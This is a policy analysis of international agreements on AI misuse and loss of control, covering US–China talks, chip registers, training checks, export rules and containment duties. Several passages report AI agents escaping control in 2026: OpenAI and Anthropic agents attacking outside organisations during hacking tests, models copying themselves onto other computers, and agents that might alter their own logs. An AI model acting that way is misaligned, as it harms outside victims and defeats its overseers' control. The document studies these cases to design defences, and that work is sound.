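Adding states each year greatly lowers the chance that an agreement holds. If each state has a 5% risk of failing each year, an agreement that depends on the same three states for five years has 15 chances to fail (3 × 5) and a 46% probability that all of them hold throughout (0.95¹⁵). If cheaper training adds four supplier states each year, there are 55 chances to fail (3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19), and the probability falls to 6%. An agreement on frontier systems avoids most of this growth as long as the leaders keep advancing. Even so, a small membership is not enough if the members are careless, since three states with a 5% yearly risk would probably have at least one failure within five years.

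Operators can sometimes reverse a loss of control, as OpenAI did when it stopped its agents in July. If they stopped half of all such failures before any lasting harm, each state's effective risk would fall from 5% to 2.5% a year, and the chance that three states all avoid a lasting failure for five years would rise from 46% to 68%. Nobody can recall published weights, so the risk of misuse doesn't fall in the same way. Loss of control still isn't necessarily the smaller problem, because good defences might limit the harm a published model does, while a superintelligence that escaped permanently might leave no chance to recover.

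Counting states can also mislead, because each may contain several developers. If Belfield's five to ten companies each had a 5% yearly risk, the chance of a year without a failure would be between 60% and 77%, even if all of them were in two countries. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because competing companies may all cut corners during the same race or rely on the same faulty test environment. If failures tend to cluster, years without any failure will be more common than the formula implies.

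A treaty that only half the supplier states joined would still be worth having if the other half were careless rather than determined to publish a dangerous model. One determined state defeats a ban on its own, but when states only might publish such a model, reducing the risk in some of them makes a failure less likely. If ten of the 20 states each reduced their annual risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of a year without a failure would rise from 36% to 54% (0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰).

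### An agreement with capable outsiders

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, designs an agreement for a world in which some capable states refuse to sign. He assumes that China and all NATO members, 33 states in total, accept a limit on the computation used to train an AI model. In this scenario, some outsiders have much less ability to develop frontier AI, but enough to matter. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, because members would put pressure on the rest, but he plans for some refusing to show that the agreement could survive it.

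His list includes many states that have no frontier developer, but it leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which are not in NATO. An agreement that relied on controlling chips would also need their cooperation, because companies there make essential parts.

How quickly members must be able to leave depends on how fast outsiders can build data centres. Finke imagines that a state that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. He assumes that the limit is roughly what one US data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If members had to keep observing the limit long after the site opened, the outsider could overtake them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier data centre in about four. Finke therefore recommends a notice period of four months, so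 that members could resume larger training runs by the time the outsider was ready.

This is shorter than the notice of withdrawal that most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had compared. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, while the Paris Agreement on climate change and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted each require a year. With a year's notice, members could remain bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened.

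Four months is long enough only if members discover the project early. If they discovered it two months after construction began, their notice period would end two months after construction finished. The outsider would still have to train a model, which takes weeks or months, so the members might not fall far behind. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. If they could, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

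Short notice also lets a member leave simply to get ahead. In Finke's scenario no member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the rules is a damaged reputation. He says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Broader membership would therefore let states make the agreement harder to leave.

### Whether the United States and China are enough

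An agreement between two states is easier to enforce. Barrett's example is the United States and Canada reducing pollution in the Great Lakes. Each country would most like to pollute while the other cleans up, but each would rather both clean up than both pollute. They can agree that each will clean up only as long as the other does. The threat to resume polluting is believable because each country would have good reason to do so if the other cheated.

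The United States and China could limit frontier training in the same way, with each free to resume if the other did. The threat to resume is less credible in a larger group. Barrett notes that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States refused to join, because abandoning it would have hurt them too. Likewise, if one small state published a dangerous model, the other members would gain nothing by publishing more of them. They would need a punishment that hurt the offender more than themselves.

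The Brookings collection discusses whether these two states could handle misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Its contributors belong to an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Chan proposes that the two governments agree on common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency hotlines. A hotline would help if a terrorist group disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other. Common guidelines would stop malicious users from choosing whichever country's models had weaker restrictions.

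Zheng Lefeng calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient". He warns of "security arbitrage", in which malicious actors seek out the least regulated systems anywhere in the world. He would start with an agreement between the two countries on the most dangerous uses, then extend it through regional bodies and the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that Chan's measures would be enough if the great powers remained hostile. He points out that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear sites, and that states have never agreed on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

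Chan's guidelines could do a great deal at first because they would cover most of today's top models. Zheng's objection becomes stronger as developers in other countries catch up. Two states could therefore delay the newest forms of misuse, but they would have to use that time to bring in other suppliers. For loss of control at the frontier, the two states would cover most of the relevant companies for longer.

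Loke and Casper suggest that the two governments start with open-weight models, which either side can download and test without trusting the other, whereas closed models are harder to check. This makes the open-weight part of the misuse problem easier to verify than loss of control, even though it will eventually involve more states. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that could develop common standards for high-risk models without waiting for a formal treaty.

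### The US–China dialogue up to December 2026

The two governments' talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 produced no substantive results. They discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the governments agreed to continue the talks and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

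On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the written statements from the meeting don't mention this.

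The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September round. By early December neither government appeared to have announced results. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade was likely to be a main subject, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

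The dialogue includes the two most important states for both risks, but has so far produced channels for talking and no announced limits on developers. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreement on that would be difficult, because Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

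The incident channel could help with both misuse and loss of control, but only if governments use it. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret, which allowed the disease to spread. International health rules then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. An AI channel would have a similar gap if the two governments never agreed on which incidents to report.

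### Legitimacy, safe havens and chips

An agreement among a few powerful states may look to other countries like an attempt to protect those states' lead. The plan by Scher and colleagues would at first give only the United States and China votes on its council. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports Xi's warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, as an alternative to expensive Western systems. China has a commercial interest in this argument because its companies publish many of the leading open models, but the complaint about access is reasonable. Qi wants US–Chinese cooperation to help other countries build their capacity to manage AI risks instead of excluding them from the technology.

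A government that thinks the rules are unfair could shelter developers who want to escape them. It might welcome a company that could no longer publish its models at home, or let foreign companies use its data centres without inspection. The members of a small agreement would then have to persuade or compel a state that had never joined it.

Control over the supply of chips gives them a way to do this. Belfield proposes that only states with internationally certified rules for frontier AI should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between six and 59 manufacturers. A state that wanted a large data centre would therefore have a strong reason to accept the rules, and one that refused would struggle to build its own training site.

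This leverage is weaker against a state that already has enough chips to train a smaller model. It could also weaken if China began selling advanced chips to countries that the United States refused to supply. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. An agreement therefore needs to include China both because it could become a chip supplier and because it is home to frontier developers.

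States with leverage can get others to comply without convincing them that the rules are fair. Barrett notes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have the most control over peacekeeping missions, but also pay most of the costs. When other states have to pay more, they press harder for changes to the rules or the membership. A small AI council might gain acceptance if its members paid for inspections and helped other countries strengthen their defences.

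The objection about legitimacy is also stronger against restrictions on misuse than against those meant to prevent loss of control. A limit on the largest training runs takes little away from a country that couldn't afford one, although it may delay the benefits of better models. A ban on publishing capable models could deprive the same country's universities and hospitals of tools they already rely on. Restrictions against misuse need the consent of more states, but give many of them less reason to agree.

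## Which obligations fit which risk

How readily a state consents to an agreement depends on what the agreement would require it to do. An agreement on misuse might require a state to pass new laws, train police and supervise laboratories, even if it has no AI industry. The table lists the main duties at each of the four steps where an agreement can apply.

| Step | Duty | Who must comply | What someone checks | Risk it mainly reduces |
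|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Limits on large runs | Frontier developers, data-centre owners | Computation used at each site | Loss of control |
| Training | Register of chips | Chipmakers, sellers, owners | Serial numbers and locations | Loss of control |
| Release or theft | Tests before release | Developers near the dangerous level | What the model can do without its refusals | Both |
| Release or theft | Security of weights | Developers, data-centre owners | Who or what could copy the file | Both |
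| Release or theft | Staged release | Developers who publish weights | The order and length of the stages | Misuse |
| Serving | Containment of internal models | Developers and testers of frontier agents | Network access, logs, shutdown drills | Loss of control |
| Serving | Screening of requests and customers | Closed services, hosts of open models | Whether dangerous requests get through | Misuse |
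| Serving | Notice of incidents | Developers, testers, governments | The time from first sign to report | Both |
| Harmful use | Screening of DNA orders | Firms that sell DNA or the machines that make it | Sequences and customers | Misuse |
| Harmful use | Criminal law | Every state | Whether laws exist and police enforce them | Misuse |
| Harmful use | Aid for defence | States that can afford it | Whether likely targets can resist an attack | Both |

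Duties aimed only at misuse fall on far more people, in far more countries, than duties aimed only at loss of control, which fall on a few organisations. This fits the simple hypothesis that the two risks escape agreements by different routes, but four of the eleven duties work against both risks.

### Checking limits on training

Limits on training, such as those in the MIRI draft, are of little use unless each government can tell whether the others are complying. Inspectors would need to find the chips, count them and establish what they had been computing.

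Finding a frontier site is fairly easy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building with that much power and cooling is visible on satellite images, and a rival state can look for it without permission. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, which is too little to detect from the air.

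A register of AI chips could start at the factory, since one Taiwanese company makes almost all AI processors. The company would record each chip's serial number, later owners would report every sale or move, and inspectors would check a random sample. If an owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them, an inspector who checks 300 entries at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the owner has moved only 16, the chance is about 5%. A register can therefore expose a diverted training cluster, but it would probably miss the 16 H200s that run a copy of Kimi K3.

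To let an inspector check what the chips computed, a developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved version. The inspector would later pick intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved version to the next, and see whether the results matched, allowing for small rounding differences. If a developer had falsified 3% of the 10,000 intervals in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, an inspector who repeated 100 of them would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one falsified interval. Repeating those 100 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $820,000 at the rental price used earlier. The inspector would need the developer's code and data, so the checks would have to be done on the developer's premises, on a machine that both governments trusted.

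Repeating a declared training run doesn't reveal an undeclared one. In a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations if each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. If the owner left a tenth of that time unexplained, it would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would thus have to account for nearly all the chips' time, including the time spent serving customers, whose requests are confidential. The slow cables that Scher and colleagues suggest would avoid much of this accounting at data centres that run models but don't train them.

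All these checks work best on a few large sites and would lose most of their value under an agreement that tried to cover every small cluster in the world.

### Rules for models inside the developer

A company could obey every limit on training and still lose control of a system it trained. The failures of 2026 suggest what rules for internal use should contain.

One rule could require staff to try to reach the internet from inside a test environment before any agent runs there, to avoid repeating Anthropic's mistake about internet access. Another should require monitoring wherever a capable agent runs, including during tests, because OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover its hacking tests. After a failure like that of OpenAI's shared server, work should not resume until a named person has explained the cause.

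An inspector can check such rules without seeing the weights, by repeating the connection test, asking for the logs from a randomly chosen day and watching staff carry out a shutdown drill. But a drill shows only that staff can stop a system that isn't resisting. Logs are useless if agents can alter them, so the developer would have to keep them on machines that the agents cannot write to.

These duties should apply to anyone who runs frontier agents with their safeguards off. An agreement that bound only frontier developers would leave out private contractors and public testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, where agents also acted against outsiders.

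The rule on reporting incidents needs a carefully chosen trigger. If OpenAI had been required to report any attack on an outsider within three days of discovering it, nothing would have changed in July, because the company announced the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its agents. But if the trigger had been the first signs of unauthorised internet access, in late May, governments would have been told roughly seven weeks earlier. A low threshold will produce many reports of harmless incidents, but that is acceptable when the alternative is to learn of a problem after it has caused damage.

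Many states should receive incident reports, even though only a few need to send them. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, and a future victim could be a hospital in a country with no AI industry. If reports went only to the US and China, the hospital would depend on one of those governments to warn it.

### Tests and staged release

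A requirement to test models before release binds the developer, and a public institute could repeat the tests. Testers should remove the model's refusals and give it the tools and light further training that a determined user would add. They should also compare the results with what people can already get from published models, because holding back a new model achieves little if an existing open one gives the same help with a virus.

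A developer whose model passes can still release it in stages. Customers first use a monitored service, chosen defenders then get early access to whatever they need to prepare, and the public gets the weights last. The monitored stage lets the developer see what people try to do with the model before it commits to publishing the weights. Moonshot's monitored stage for Kimi K3 lasted only eleven days. A compulsory 90-day period would have delayed the weights by about two and a half more months, a large addition to a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. All supplier states would need roughly the same minimum period, because a developer in a state with a shorter one could publish an equally capable model first.

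Sites that distribute model files could have a duty to remove copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Uploaders can avoid a search for suspicious labels by leaving the labels off, so the sites would have to test the files themselves. Companies that run open models for paying customers can do more by screening requests, checking who is asking and warning other hosts about customers they have banned. RUSI reviewed five hosts and none publicly described compulsory screening, so a legal duty to screen might make a real difference. It would not cover people who run models at home.

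### What every state could have to do

Someone who gets past all these controls still needs materials, a laboratory or access to a victim's network. The duties at this step apply almost everywhere.

Firms that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. An attacker may split a sequence among several firms or choose one that doesn't check, so firms need to share warnings and every country with a supplier needs to require the same checks. Authorities can enforce this requirement by placing disguised orders and seeing whether a firm fills them, without reading its confidential records. Sellers of machines that make DNA would need a similar duty, because buyers could otherwise use the machines to avoid screening.

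Criminal law is suited to people who intend harm and can be found. It is poorly suited to loss of control, because a careless owner doesn't intend harm. The small firm from Dickson's argument, which leaves an agent trading without logs or supervision, might break no criminal law until the agent had done serious damage. States could close that gap by requiring anyone who gives an agent access to money or outside computers to keep records and be able to stop the agent. This duty to guard against loss of control would apply to far more than the frontier developers.

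UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent for requiring every state to police private actors. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires states to withhold support from non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, including helping or financing them, and must control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export rules. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including any that would not have signed a treaty.

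This is useful for a weakest-link problem, and parts of the resolution already apply to AI. States must outlaw private attempts to make biological weapons, whether the method came from a textbook or a chatbot. The resolution's definition of related materials also includes technology on national control lists that could help someone design or produce such weapons. A government that put a dangerous model on its list could argue that its duty to control exports covered the model's weights.

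Resolution 1540 has no inspectors. A Security Council committee reviews the reports that states send in, and some states took years to send their first. The resolution also invites states to help governments that need it. An agreement that requires states to pass laws should also provide for aid, because a state without a competent police laboratory won't acquire one by passing a law.

A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 would be easier to aim at misusers than at suppliers. The United States, China and France, the states most likely to supply open models near the frontier, are permanent members of the Council and can veto any text. They could agree to make every country prosecute people who build weapons with AI while refusing any duty on their own developers. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, some governments objected to fifteen states making law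 for all the others. That objection would be stronger for AI models, which have many lawful uses, than for biological weapons, which private groups have no lawful reason to own.

### China's draft export rules

Two governments tried narrower controls in 2026, and China's are the more elaborate. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of six of the 23 AI technologies among them and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

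The entry on large models covers their weights, source code, design and training methods. It would apply to a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, one with at least two trillion parameters, or one in the global top ten for certain abilities. Accounts differ on how these tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) ties the last two to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, presents the three tests as alternatives. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal does too, and treats important data as a separate ground for control with its own exceptions, one of which requires that such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total. The law firms' reading, that any one test is enough,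 is more convincing because it explains the separate exceptions.

The size test currently matters most in practice. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and the highest estimate was about a fifth of that. Four had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The results of the two tests differ so much because models like Kimi K3 use only a small part of their weights at a time. By the earlier rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁶ ÷ (6.24 × 10²³ per trillion tokens)).

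ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model. Z.AI already claims that 750 billion weights are enough to match models with two to three trillion. The ranking test might catch such a model, but it doesn't specify who does the ranking. It also covers usage, safety and training efficiency, not only performance, so a model could need a licence just for being among the ten safest.

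Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how a foreign user gets the model. The ministry told reporters how it treats each route, and IT之家 (2026) reprinted its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*.

| How a restricted model reaches a user abroad | Treatment in the proposal | Who can monitor its use |
|---|---|---|
| Online service or app | Outside the controls | The developer |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Licence | The customer |
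| Developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | The developer |
| Lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls | Usually nobody |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence; no control once public | Nobody, for private copies |

Under the proposal, publication gets an automatic licence, while a private sale to one identified company may need full approval. Rules meant mainly to prevent misuse would treat publication most strictly, because it can't be undone and leaves most users unmonitored. The proposal makes more sense as protection for Chinese technology. ChinaTalk likewise places the rules on frontier models among those concerned mainly with intellectual property.

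The ministry's plan for updating the catalogue has the same problem. In its answers, the ministry promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A country protecting its lead has no reason to guard an obsolete design. In Toner's terms, the ministry has a frontier target, whereas preventing misuse calls for a fixed-capability one.

Other entries deal directly with misuse. They would ban exports of certain AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and require an export licence for some tools that find software flaws. The biomedical part of the list would ban exports of techniques that give dangerous microbes new functions or adapt them by passing them repeatedly through hosts. But Akin notes that every AI entry exempts technology already in the public domain, so China's controls would no longer apply to a tool once anyone had published it.

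The ministry also cites keeping AI under human control as a reason for the rules. But the proposal governs technology that crosses the border. It doesn't limit what developers in China may train or set a standard for how they supervise their own agents, so a Chinese company could comply fully and still have a failure like OpenAI's.

The proposal may help a future agreement most by requiring developers to tell the government before they publish a model, even when the licence is automatic. If China and the United States later agreed on tests for open models, Beijing could make passing them a condition of the licence without creating a new procedure. The computing threshold would also be familiar to American officials. A 2023 US executive order and a Californian law both used 10²⁶ FLOP, ChinaTalk points out. The size test will cover more models as developers build larger ones. In September Alibaba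 announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, The Straits Times reports.

Although the list is still only proposed, exporters have had to register since 16 October before transferring any technology on it, including transfers they had begun but not finished. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), they must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use. A developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient to name. ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include open release. It adds that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

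The registration duty also applies when control of a technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk links this provision to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, but a Chinese security review led to its reversal. Under the new rule, a developer could not easily escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters. Such moves are one way a safe haven might undermine an agreement. The ministry also offers easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for sharing technology and building capacity. An agreement that asked poorer states to accept restrictions could offer them the same kind of inducement.

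The consultation closed on 15 November. According to Akin's account, posted five days later, the catalogue changes were still proposals, and both the list of technologies and the range of activities that companies must register were unsettled. The registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

### The US directive on two closed models

The American control applied to a different step, the use of models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) listed the ban on 22 June, and its 6 July issue listed the withdrawal of what it called an export control order.

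China's proposal would control some transfers of a powerful model's weights but let foreigners use the model online. The US government did the reverse when it cut off foreign users, whose access it later restored. It could do this only because Anthropic had never published the weights.

The directive was a quick but badly aimed protection against misuse. It covered foreign nationals regardless of intent and left American criminals with access. A determined foreign user could also pretend to be someone else, as the operator behind the chikungunya request did when Anthropic banned him. Foreign hospitals and security teams that followed the rules were more likely than such users to lose a tool they could use for defence. The directive did nothing about open models with similar abilities.

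It had even less effect on loss of control. Barring outside customers does not stop a company from running a model internally, where the model may have access to research code and many more chips. A user's nationality also does not affect how likely an agent is to evade its operators. A government worried about that risk would need to order the company to restrict what the model can access, or to stop running it.

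If the two governments combined their methods, they could control both online access and the transfer of weights. That would be a useful start on preventing misuse of the newest models, but training and internal use would still need separate rules.

### Duties that serve both risks, and duties that conflict

A duty to secure model weights is the clearest example of an obligation that helps with both risks. Guards, encryption and limits on staff access stop a thief from copying a model. A limit on how fast data can leave the building would also slow a system that tried to copy itself out. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 TB. If the machines holding a model of that size could send out only one megabyte a second in total, copying it out would take about 18 days (1.56 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1.56 million seconds), and monitors would have that long to notice. The limit wouldn't stop a system from setting up a published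 model on somebody else's computer, as the closed models did in Palisade's test. Securing weights therefore protects more when fewer capable models are public.

Tests also help with both misuse and loss of control, but only if developers run them early. Misuse tests can wait until just before release, but developers have to test for loss of control before they give the model broad access to their own systems. One evaluation at that earlier point could cover hacking, biology and evasion of oversight, and a second before release could catch anything that later training added.

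Such tests can create the danger they are meant to measure. The agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 did so during hacking tests with some safeguards off, and a thorough test for misuse requires turning some safeguards off. Suppose each institute that tests frontier agents has a 1% chance a year of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape a year is then about 3% with three institutes and 26% with 30 (1 − 0.99³⁰). An agreement with many members should therefore let them share a few well-protected test sites and send observers, instead of requiring every state to run its own tests.

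Publishing open models would let the United States and China examine each other's systems, as Loke and Casper suggest, but it would also give those models to everyone else. States could get some of the benefit by letting foreign inspectors test a closed model on the developer's premises. However, the inspectors would see less than they could with their own copy, and each inspector given deeper access is another person who might steal the weights. Governments outside a small agreement would also have to trust the inspectors' results without checking them.

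Incident reports raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. A full account of how an agent broke into a network helps other developers prevent a repeat, but it may also teach criminals the method. The developer could send the technical details to affected organisations and other testers immediately, and publish them once the owners have repaired the flaw. Only the details of the method should be delayed, because other states need to know immediately that a system has escaped, even if nobody can yet explain how.
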